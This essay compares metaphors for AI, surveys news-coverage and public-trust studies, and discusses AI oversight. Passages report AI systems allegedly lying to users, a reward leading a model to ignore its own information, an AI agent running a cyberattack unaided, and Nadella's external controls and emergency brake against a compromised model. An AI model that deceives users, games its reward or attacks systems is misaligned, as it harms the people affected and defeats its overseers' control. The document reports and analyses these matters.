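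Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep AI under control by familiar methods, not that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

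Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research product is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the product is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. They argue that diffusion is slower because organisations have to change how they work, and that this gives institutions time to adapt.

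Narayanan and Kapoor then discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and conclude that people who see AI as normal technology should choose very different safeguards from people who see it as humanlike. For catastrophic risks, they favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. To stop scam emails, they put more hope in filters than in a model that refuses to write persuasive messages.

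Prospect contrasts the essay with the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that AI systems have lied to their users and is "pretty sure" they knew it. If he is right, the problem doesn't come from how people use the tool. The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests a position between these two, because a reward chosen by developers led a model to disregard its own information. A manufacturer can be responsible for a product that misleads people, regardless of what happens inside it.

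Other critics dislike the label. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objects that "normal technology" makes people think of smartphones, apps and autocorrect. Another replies that Narayanan doesn't seem to expect AI to stay narrow and tool-like forever. In an interview, Narayanan had said that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents may or may not fully pass that test, but people now leave them to work alone on programming jobs for hours, which they don't do with ordinary tools such as hammers or spreadsheets.

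A system can stop fitting the word "tool" because nobody is watching it, even if it has no goals of its own. People usually picture a tool with somebody making decisions all the time, but *Superintelligence 15* separates how far a system pursues goals from how far a person oversees it. The guide also describes hypothetical "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers day and night and writes popular science books without trying to bring about any particular result.

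In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first known cyberattack that an AI agent ran from start to finish, an extreme case that Neely (2026) describes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. The agent read security patches, built working exploits and broke into a server without human direction. Somebody presumably started it, and calling the agent that person's tool is a fair way to say who should answer for the attack. But the word "tool" is much less useful to a company that wants to know what its own agent might do between instructions.

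Supervision also costs money, and it slows the work if a person has to understand every step. *Superintelligence 15* suggests that closely supervised systems might lose out to more independent ones, especially where supervision mostly guards against rare disasters. Companies therefore have a reason to remove the supervision that made "tool" an accurate description, but also to keep using the word because it is reassuring.

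In *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's next discussion, a participant takes Bostrom's deeper doubt to be that a strong enough search for solutions is more or less a goal, so a powerful tool would be dangerous in the same ways as an agent. In one of Bostrom's examples from the book, a program searched for a circuit that would produce a regular signal. Its successful design worked by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which the researchers had not foreseen. The participant's own intuition is that tools are safer because they are more transparent. Someone who runs a constraint solver, a program that finds solutions meeting fixed conditions, can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge from it. That seems right, but people understand much less about how a large language model works.

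### The agent

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the compromise term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people still set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. The term keeps the technical sense of "agent" (a system that plans and acts), which differs from the word's use in economics and law, without implying that the system has human motives or moral responsibility.

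Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its office furniture. It is an agent in the technical sense because it compares suppliers and places orders by itself. An economist would ask about its incentives. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different interests and usually knows more than the principal. An estate agent on commission, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a high price. No contract covers every situation, so if developers rewarded the AI only for low prices, it might order chairs that break within a month. In law, an agent's acts bind the party it represents, so a lawyer would ask whether the company has to pay for the chairs.

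Maas's entry for "agent" mostly uses the economists' sense of the word. It covers incentives, incomplete contracts, and harmful interactions among many agents that nobody would predict from studying one of them. Lawyers have been more reluctant to apply the legal sense to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which makes it a tool. A company that buys goods through a program will usually have to pay for them whether the program is called a tool or an agent.

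In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat the most advanced AI models as insider risks (Nadella, 2026). An insider risk is the danger from someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee who copies customer records or falls for a fraudulent email. Even without malice, he wrote, a model with access to important systems may get something wrong or fall under an attacker's control, as a capable employee may.

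Nadella contrasts models with ordinary software, whose behaviour engineers could trace to a particular piece of code. Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asks how to contain a model that nobody fully trusts. Companies already manage powerful employees by establishing who they are, limiting what they can access, logging their activity and putting boundaries between parts of the business.

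Nadella thinks the controls must sit outside the model so that it can't tamper with them, a principle he traces to computer security in the 1970s. He would therefore separate the model from the software that organises its work and from the set of actions it can take. Companies can use one model to check another, but may end up with one opaque system monitoring another. He also wants models' written reasoning to stay readable, though he doesn't think anyone can depend on it. Every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

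Nadella calls that last measure an emergency brake. Constantin (2026), *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, uses the brake metaphor in its title, while another headline on the same article uses the insider metaphor. The two don't match, since a brake belongs to a machine and an insider is a person, but combining them is sensible because a company can halt, copy and test a model in ways that it can't with a person.

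The insider comparison covers more kinds of danger than "tool" does. Limited access and good records help against an honest mistake, an outside attack and a model that pursues the wrong goal, so a company can act before it knows which of them it faces and without deciding whether the model has intentions. Neely, who reports that Nadella repeated the comparison at a bank's event in Sydney in November, gives the example of a brilliant analyst who doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Neely thinks most companies settle both questions for an AI system with a single click.

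The comparison fits less well in other respects. An employee who is tempted to steal knows that she may lose her job or go to prison, but it isn't clear that any such threat works on a model. Employees also differ from one another, while a thousand copies of a model may make the same mistake on the same day. Nadella partly addresses this by saying that no important outcome should depend on a single model.

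A more serious problem with comparing a model to an employee is that a faulty model has a supplier who may share the blame, while a dishonest clerk does not. Microsoft is one of the largest of these suppliers. Nadella writes that a provider's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility". The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that this leaves the cost and the liability with buyers. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, because people who think about insiders look at the deployer's controls and forget the developer's training. It is less fair to the whole proposal. Holding deployers responsible does not clear developers, and Nadella also calls for prompt disclosure to the people affected by a failure and for sharing the details across the industry, which would place demands on suppliers too.

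### The companion

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA and found that people credited it with understanding. Freire and colleagues describe this "ELIZA effect" and argue that fluent models may strengthen it. Someone who knows she is talking to a computer may still respond as if it had a mind. They note that psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. People can call a system an agent without supposing it feels anything. "Companion" suggests experience as well, because we expect a companion to care about us.

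Mishra and Henriksen argue that companies encourage the companion metaphor by giving their systems names, personalities and a warm manner, because engagement brings in data, which brings in profit. The metaphor implies a relationship between two parties, neither of whom operates the other. It leaves out the company, which can change the companion's character in an update, raise the price or close the service.

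Dependence on chatbots is one of Leo XIV's main concerns. He writes that they are always available and excessively "affectionate", and can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". In his view, a person who turns to them in place of other people ends up in "a world of mirrors" and misses the experience of dealing with someone different. He thinks regulation can protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, and the legislatures that have passed laws on companion chatbots share some of his concern.

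He also calls the imitation of human feeling deceptive, particularly for the most vulnerable. This is an unusual kind of deception, since many users know they are talking to a program. If Freire and colleagues are right that such knowledge may not be enough, then a notice saying "I am an AI" gives these users information they already have and doesn't change their emotional response. The notice is still useful for people who mistake the program for a person, such as a child or a confused elderly man.

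Privacy is a more practical problem. People tell a friend things they wouldn't type into a search engine, but when the friend is a chatbot, a company owns the record. Maas lists privacy under "companion", together with deception, excessive trust and human dignity. His entry for "advisor", which includes therapists, adds medical confidentiality and fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put a client's interests first. The advisor comparison seems to me the better basis for a rule. A legislator who used it could forbid a companion chatbot to steer a lonely user towards a more expensive subscription, without having to decide whether friendship with a machine is good for people.

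The case for companions begins with what a lonely person would otherwise be doing, which may well be watching television. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, lets someone tell the same story repeatedly and gives a shy person a way to rehearse a difficult conversation. There is some evidence that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of their studies, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week.

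A week is too short to show whether people become dependent. The disagreement with Leo XIV is largely about whether companions replace human company or add to it, and the answer probably varies by user. Both sides also say little about the accuracy of companions' answers, although a lonely person may ask a companion about her medication as readily as about her day.

### Six metaphors and one incident

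The table compares these four metaphors with the bullshitter and the parrot. Its entries, like those in Maas's atlas, are arguments about each metaphor's implications. A careful speaker can use any of the six metaphors without accepting every implication in its row.

| Metaphor | Assumption | Likely culprit | Risk in view | Risk out of view | Favoured remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullshitter | The system answers without regard to truth | The developer that rewarded pleasing answers, or the system itself | Confident falsehoods | Harm from accurate answers and competent actions | A legal duty to take care over truth |
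| Parrot | The system recombines its training text without understanding it | The developer that gathered the text | Prejudice, undocumented data, misplaced trust | Misuse or misalignment of very capable systems | Documented data and restraint about what to build |
| Oracle | The system knows, and people only have to ask | The user who believed it | Uncritical reliance | The developer's part in making answers sound certain | Checking and education; in the technical sense, confinement to answering |
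| Tool | A person directs each use | The user, or the maker of a defective product | Misuse and defects | What happens during long unsupervised work | Product safety rules, training, better settings |
| Agent | The system acts for someone, with some discretion | The system, or the organisation that gave it the task | Misalignment, excess of authority, hijacking by an attacker | The developer's choices in training | Narrow permissions, records, a way to stop it |
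| Companion | The system has a relationship with the user | The company that designed it to attract affection | Dependence, deception, loss of privacy | Wrong answers on practical matters | Limits on emotional design, data protection |

Suppose a credit union offers its members an assistant called Robin, which runs on another firm's language model. Robin answers questions about accounts and can move money. Martin, a widower, has chatted with it most evenings since the spring. One night he mentions that he is short of money for his daughter's wedding, and Robin replies that he can close his five-year savings bond early without a penalty. Martin writes "do whatever you think best". Robin closes the bond, which incurs a $1,900 penalty.

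Someone who regards Robin as a bullshitter would ask whether it had access to the bond's terms and what the developer rewarded in training. If customers' satisfaction ratings shaped the model, a pleasant answer about penalties is not very surprising. Someone who regards Robin as a parrot would say that "without a penalty" often appears in advertising for savings accounts, and that the credit union should have taken the terms straight from its records and never let a text generator state them.

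If Robin is a false oracle, the trouble started when Martin believed it. The credit union might add a warning and a link to the terms. It could also make Robin an oracle in Bostrom's sense, which can answer questions but not move money. Robin then couldn't have closed the bond, but Martin might have closed it himself, relying on the same answer.

A manager who calls Robin a tool would look for a bad setting, such as a missing confirmation screen, and might add that Martin had used Robin carelessly. Martin's lawyer could agree that Robin is a tool and argue that it was defective.

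If Robin is an agent, we have to ask whose agent it was, since it spoke for the credit union and acted for Martin. If it spoke with the credit union's authority, its promise may bind the credit union, in which case Martin gets his $1,900 back. A security manager who had read Nadella would ask why Robin had permission to close a bond on the basis of one vague sentence, and would want an employee to approve such requests.

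Only the companion metaphor gives much weight to the months of evening conversation. They may explain why Martin didn't check the terms and why he left the decision to Robin. An investigator would want to know whether the credit union had designed Robin to seem like a friend, and how much of what Martin told Robin the credit union had kept. Even so, a confirmation screen showing the penalty would probably have protected his savings better than making Robin less friendly.

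## What news coverage says language models are

Most people are more likely to meet a metaphor for AI in the news than in philosophy journals or essays on computer security. In July 2025 NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". A newsletter essay, *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, objected that the apology came from xAI, the company that built and operates Grok. News outlets around the world later reported another apology from Grok, for images it had generated. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* explains that a user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology" and it produced a plausible one, which was not a company statement.

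The NBC headline didn't mention the company that had made the statement, and the later stories reported a statement that nobody had made. Freire and colleagues suggest a grammatical reason why readers might miss this. A verb such as "say" makes its subject a speaker, so "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as someone who means to tell us something. Critics naturally collect the worst headlines, so researchers have to count such wording in a large set of articles to find out how common it is.

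### Methods of counting

The oldest method is hand coding, in which people read each text and assign it to a category. Usually two people code the same texts separately and check how often they agree. In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) studied health coverage in three British and American newspapers from 1980 to 2019. They recorded whether articles presented AI as replacing doctors, as outperforming them, or as a person. They found no personification in the 2015 articles, but by 2019 it was the most common of the three. Human coders can recognise irony and quotation, but they work too slowly to code 50,000 sentences.

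Software can label the roles that words play in a sentence, using a database of typical situations, which linguists call semantic frames, and the participants in each. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" indicates the Warning frame, with the artists as the speakers and the images as the topic. In "the AI warned the artists", the AI would be the speaker. Researchers can therefore separate sentences in which AI speaks or thinks from those in which people talk about it.

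AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, introduced, uses pronouns instead. The program hides the name of the technology in a sentence and asks a language model to fill the gap. It then compares the probability of a human pronoun, such as "he" or "she", with that of a non-human one, such as "it":

A = log(P_human / P_non-human).

If the model gives human pronouns a probability of 30% and non-human ones 10%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means both are equally likely. The average in a random sample of sentences about technology was −3.28, which makes non-human pronouns about 27 times as likely as human ones, so most technical writing is far from treating software as a person.

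Cheng and colleagues checked the scores against their own reading of 400 sentences, and the sentences they judged anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average. The method currently works only for English, and it can give a high score to a sentence that denies a model is like a person. One of their examples, which begins "Large language models don't actually think", scores high because thinking is something people do.

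More recently, researchers have used language models to code texts according to written instructions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) instructed its model not to count denials as endorsements, and to class "AI creates content" as anthropomorphic but not "AI is used to create content". This standard is strict, since people also use active verbs for ordinary machines, as when they say that a dishwasher cleans the plates.

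AnthroScore and these instructions detect only wording that makes AI sound human, so they would miss a column that called ChatGPT a parrot or a tsunami. Researchers still find other metaphors largely by reading. The studies surveyed in *Metaphors for AI* found that the media compare AI to human beings, animals and natural forces, and its development to a war, a race or a dance.

### Six months before and after ChatGPT

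*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The study used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Searches found 5,846 articles with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and software labelled the semantic frames in each of those sentences.

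The number of articles rose from an average of 132 a month to 842. The abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but these figures show a little more than a sixfold rise. Even that may be somewhat too high, because the team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

Coverage also became more concerned with danger. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame, such as Warning or Risky situation, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because a word like "risk" can also appear in a story about AI preventing a risk, the team had two people hand-code 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One coder, a computer scientist, found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other, a social scientist, found 31% and 67.5%. The two agreed on about four sentences in five, so the increase is unlikely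 to come from one person's opinion of AI. These percentages cover only sentences that already concerned danger, so they don't mean that two thirds of AI coverage was alarming.

Ryazanov and colleagues' counts suggest that the change came mainly from vague dangers and secondly from specific ones such as fraud and abuse, although they themselves give the reverse order. Sentences about unspecified or very broad risks rose from 26 to 56 for the first coder and from 32 to 61 for the second, the largest increase of any group. Sentences about crime and cheating rose from 9 to 17 and from 4 to 16. Sentences about threats to humanity's existence also increased, but their share of the sentences that presented AI as a danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. A reader in early 2023 would often have learned that AI was risky without learning whether the risk came from criminals, careless companies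 or the system itself.

The share of sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.22% before the launch to 2.33% after it. The decline is surprising because many critics assume that coverage has steadily made AI seem more human.

Much of that fall comes from one cliché becoming less common. In the summer of 2022, when image generators were new, news sites ran many stories on what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. Such sentences made up more than a fifth of the human-like ones before the launch and less than a tenth afterwards. Without them, the human-like share would have fallen from roughly 2.5% to 2.2%.

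The count also includes only sentences that called the thinker or speaker "AI". After November 2022 journalists could write "ChatGPT said" instead. In a separate analysis of those sentences, ChatGPT's most common roles mostly involved communication. So the study is good evidence against a steady rise in human-like uses of the word "AI", but weaker evidence about chatbots. Although sentences describing AI in human-like terms became less frequent within AI coverage, their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was so much more coverage, so an ordinary newspaper reader would have met them more often.

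The two coders disagreed far more about human-like wording than about danger. They gave the same label to 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The computer scientist was more likely to see an established technical term, as in "machine learning", where the social scientist saw a comparison with a person. Both found that human terms for particular tasks, especially communicating, grew more than any other kind of wording.

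Cheng and colleagues used AnthroScore to measure human-like wording in 13,719 headlines and opening lines of news articles that cited research papers. They found more of it there than in the papers' abstracts, but no significant rise over time. Such wording did become more common in research abstracts. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) used a later version of the score and found at least one anthropomorphic sentence in just over 40% of abstracts about language models in January 2023 and in 48% by December 2024. Journalists who want to avoid such language therefore have to reword their sources.

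### Why estimates run from under 1% to 88%

Later studies seem to contradict one another. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, found some anthropomorphic description of AI in 88% of news articles. But according to News From The States, Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues studied mental verbs such as "learns" in news writing from around the world and were surprised by how seldom writers described AI in human terms. Even when writers used "learns", the context showed that they weren't always treating the technology as a person.

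Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, help to explain the difference because they counted in several ways. They collected 18,032 articles about AI that 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East published between 2022 and 2024. Only 1,631 were mainly about language models. Of these, 742 presented the model as an agent, loosely meaning something that acts. 144 went further and described it as having mental abilities, but none described it as having feelings.

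| Study | Texts counted | Wording counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shardlow and colleagues | News articles on language technology | Any anthropomorphic description | 88% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | Articles mainly about language models | The model acts | 45.5% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | Articles mainly about language models | The model has mental abilities | 8.8% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | All articles about AI | A language model has mental abilities | 0.8% |
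| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences mentioning AI, after ChatGPT's launch | "AI" thinks or speaks | 2.33% |

Part of the gap is arithmetic, because if 2.33% of sentences describe AI as human-like and they are scattered at random, about a fifth of articles with ten sentences on AI will contain at least one. The rest depends on what counts as anthropomorphism. Researchers who include "the model answers the question" will find it almost everywhere, but they will find little if they require a word like "believes". The strict count seems more useful to me for studying blame and trust, because readers are used to machines doing things but not believing things. However, it misses cases such as "Grok issues apology", where an ordinary action verb implies a good deal about responsibility.

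Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that mental wording varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. The New York Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP used it disproportionately often. This suggests that house style and individual writers matter more than national culture. Some articles used human terms when repeating companies' marketing, others as convenient shorthand, and a few to attack the technology, for instance by calling chatbots bullshitters. A program that counts human terms would not distinguish such insults from marketing. Plain denials appeared in only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as the subject.

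### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Hardly any study measures both human-like wording and the dangers that articles cover. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closest to measuring the dangers. They used GPT-4o to find articles that reported harm or possible harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The 12,385 articles it found were published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o's sorting matched their own well on a sample of 300.

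Misuse by malicious people appeared in 31% of these articles in the United States and 39% in Australia, with the other countries in between. Failures and limitations of the systems themselves appeared less often, with the highest shares in Israel (21%) and the United States (about 20%). The main topic in the United States was social, economic and environmental harm, such as inequality, which 37% of the articles covered.

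These categories don't separate misuse from misalignment cleanly. The category for system failures includes both a chatbot with flimsy safeguards and a machine that escapes human control. Left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about the first, and right-leaning ones about the second, including the possibility that AI might "annihilat[e] humankind". Misuse accounted for 43% of the articles in right-leaning outlets, partly because they included complaints that the government was using AI to promote left-wing views. Left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right material. Readers of both could therefore agree that misuse is the main danger but blame opposite political sides.

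Over-reliance and loss of human autonomy, the dangers that the oracle and companion metaphors bring out, received the least coverage, appearing in about 9% of articles. Left-leaning outlets gave examples such as doctors accepting an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about loneliness and the loss of human connection. The 9% figure is rough because GPT-4o was least accurate on this category.

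*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models and health. TikTok and Reddit users discussed wellbeing and mental health care more than professional writers did, and risks less. Their posts also varied more in how human they made the systems sound. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort may therefore have learned about it from the sources that discussed risks least. Across all five channels, discussion of risk was mostly about inaccurate information, and explanations of how a language model produces its answers were rare.

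There is much less evidence on AI agents. *Metaphors for AI* found no detailed study of the "agent" metaphor or of the metaphors used in AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment". Jack Stilgoe questioned the guardrail metaphor after a headline reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. He asked whether guardrails would help, or whether we should move to a different path.

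Nguyen and Wischnewski published their study in May 2026, but the news articles they analyzed stop in 2024, as do those analyzed by Allaham, Zhou and their colleagues. The studies therefore miss any coverage of the Kiro outage, Nadella's comparison of models to insiders and the first cyberattack that an AI agent ran by itself. Coverage of loss of control may well have grown since 2024.

### Coverage by region and language

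Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI and reduce it to keywords, such as "risk" or "progress". North American stories had a cautionary moral more often, by about 15 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. North American coverage was more negative in general. About 33% of its AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, as were 41% of its stories that were not mainly about AI.

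They conclude that the caution mostly reflects habits of North American journalism rather than a special fear of AI. That is plausible, but the adjustment may be too strong. Their prompt asked the models whether the story presented AI positively or negatively, so adjusting for the answer may remove some of the caution they wanted to explain. In addition, the Chinese sample consisted of China Daily and the South China Morning Post, which publish in English and may differ from what most people in China read.

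Generalising from English-language coverage is risky. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,466 Spanish-language articles from six national outlets. Before 2023, articles discussed what AI could do alongside worries about jobs, governance and human identity. Afterwards they focused, mostly positively, on universities and cultural organisations using AI. Ryazanov and colleagues had found the opposite change on English-language sites.

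The two results are not strictly comparable. The Chilean articles run from as early as 2000 for some outlets to October 2024, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends in May 2023, when ChatGPT was still new. Bucchi and colleagues grouped articles by the words that occur together and measured emotion with a word list, a method that can't identify who is afraid of what. Still, if ChatGPT's launch had made journalists everywhere more alarmed, the Chilean articles should have shown some sign of it.

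The tone of coverage also varies with its subject and sources. Health coverage in the study by Zhou and colleagues was mostly positive and became more so, and Piper and Pearman found that North American newspapers covered AI more favorably in healthcare than in politics. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that the tone was generally cautious but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

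### From what people read to what they believe

Content analysis covers the articles readers could have seen, but it can't show which ones they read, because an article nobody opened counts as much as one a million people read. Most of these studies also leave out pictures. If a reporter calls ChatGPT "software" and an editor puts a picture of a humanoid robot above the story, an analysis of the text records only the reporter's choice. Better Images of AI, a project led by Tania Duarte of the British non-profit We and AI, addresses the pictures used to depict AI.

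Even if we knew exactly what people read, we wouldn't know how they interpreted it. Some readers may take "the AI thinks" as a figure of speech, as most people take "the car doesn't want to start". Others may distrust the newspaper or rely on their own daily experience with a chatbot. News coverage may have more influence on which subjects people think about than on their opinions of those subjects, an idea that communication researchers call agenda-setting. If so, the many articles on misuse could make readers regard misuse as important without persuading them of any particular remedy.

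Public opinion can also influence news coverage. In Chile, coverage became more positive at about the time surveys found growing optimism about AI. The newspapers may have made their readers more optimistic, or editors may have noticed that readers liked the new tools. Reporters and readers could also both have been responding to ChatGPT, which they started using in the same months. Randomised experiments and surveys of people's own metaphors are better evidence of what readers believe than news coverage is.

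The counts are still useful to anyone designing such an experiment. If fewer than one AI article in a hundred attributes mental abilities to a language model, a test article in which a chatbot believes, wants and decides in every paragraph contains much more of this language than most readers come across. The test article could therefore have a large effect in the laboratory even if ordinary news coverage has a small one.

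## What people compare AI to, and how that goes with trust

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words. They then said how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it.

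The team recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question, which left 11,790 metaphors.

### Twenty common comparisons

To group the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then found 50 groups, which covered about 80% of the answers. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors", so the number 20 depends partly on their judgement. For instance, they put answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". They assigned leftover answers to the nearest metaphor if it was similar enough.

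Participants most often compared AI to tools (such as calculators and Swiss Army knives) and brains, at about 10% each. Neither of the academics' metaphors, the parrot (2021) and the bullshitter (2024), formed a group of its own. The animal group included a few parrots, and the closest comparison to a bullshitter was probably one participant's uncle, who is right half the time and says a lot without understanding the context. The oracle was better represented, since the "genie" group included fortune tellers and the "god" group consisted of beings that know everything.

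The table lists 13 of the 20 metaphors. The last column shows the difference in trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, between people who used the metaphor and otherwise similar people who didn't.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change | None found |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change | +0.15 |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | −0.10 |
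| Assistant | 8% | Rose | None found |
| Robot | 8% | Rose | None found |
| Computer | 7% | Fell | None found |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell | −0.17 |
| Child | 4% | Rose | −0.17 |
| Synthesizer | 3% | Fell | −0.22 |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose | None found |
| Friend | 2% | Rose | None found |
| God | 1% | Rose | +0.16 |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change | −0.60 |

"Thief" has by far the largest difference in trust, but only 57 people used it, and the result for "god" is based on 141 people. "Assistant", "friend" and "teacher" were associated with higher trust when the researchers looked at the metaphors alone. The difference disappeared once they controlled for how warm and competent each answer made AI sound, which suggests that these metaphors go with trust because they present AI as warm and competent.

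### Scoring human-likeness, warmth and competence

The team counted a metaphor as human-like if its AnthroScore was above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher".

They measured warmth with a list of words that earlier research had linked to warm or cold people. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold words, which gives a direction *a* running from cold to warm. The warmth of a metaphor with embedding *e* is then

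W = cos(*e*, *a*),

the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Competence works in the same way with a different list of words.

This method can handle thousands of answers, but its scores reflect vocabulary more than attitude. An answer comparing AI to a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scored as warm, and so did one about a gentle dog that might suddenly bite. On average, every dominant metaphor scored as warm and competent except "thief", which scored as competent but cold.

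Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes. Roughly 20% to 30% of the metaphors were human-like in any month, so most people still compared AI to something other than a person. Average warmth was only about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the 41% rise was small in absolute terms.

The makeup of the sample also changed. White participants made up 74% of the sample in the first month and 63% in the last, and men's share fell from about 50% to 46%, with a low of 38% in January 2024. Women and participants of color gave more human-like metaphors, so these changes may explain some of the increase, but probably only a small part, since a shift of about ten points can't move the average much unless the groups differ enormously. The release of new chatbots and growing familiarity with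 them are more likely explanations. However, the study ends in August 2024, before many people had used an AI agent.

### What an r² of 0.21 means

Cheng and colleagues summarise the link with trust in a figure called r². Suppose we have to guess each participant's trust score. We could guess the average for everybody, or we could use a statistical model that knows something about each person. Then

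r² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of guessing the average).

An r² of 0 means a model predicts no better than guessing the average every time, and an r² of 1 means it predicts perfectly. The model scored 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to adopt AI, which leaves 79% and 82% of the variation unexplained. Because r² uses squared errors, the typical error falls by less than these scores suggest. For trust, the square root of 0.79 is about 0.89, so the model's typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

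The abstract of "From tools to thieves" attributes these figures to the metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, but the model also included each person's age, gender, race and AI use, and the month of the survey. Those other variables alone gave 0.12 for trust and 0.10 for adoption. Adding the 20 metaphors raised the figures by 0.03 and 0.02, and adding the three scores raised them by a further 0.06 and 0.05. Together, the metaphors and scores therefore explain about a further 9% of the variation in trust.

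That is a respectable result for a single typed sentence. A metaphor can also matter despite a low r². If one person in 200 calls AI a thief, the word can't explain much of the variation in trust across the population, however strongly those few people distrust AI. But nobody could use these results to predict a person's trust in a chatbot from her metaphor.

Human-likeness mattered much less for trust than warmth or competence. Trust differed by 0.24 points between human-like metaphors and others, but by 1.26 points between the lowest and highest warmth scores. This is consistent with the result for the thief metaphor, which is also human-like.

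### Gender, race and age

Women trusted AI less than men did and were less willing to adopt it. Women and non-binary people gave metaphors that were more often human-like but portrayed AI as less warm and less competent. They more often compared AI to robots and genies, while men more often compared it to teachers, search engines and computers. Women's lower trust suggests that seeing AI as human-like is not enough to produce trust.

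Participants of color, and Black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants did. Their metaphors made AI seem warmer, more competent and more human-like, and they more often compared it to a genie or a god. White participants were more likely to compare it to a search engine. Cheng and colleagues found this surprising, since researchers have documented AI systems that work badly for people who aren't white or that repeat racial stereotypes.

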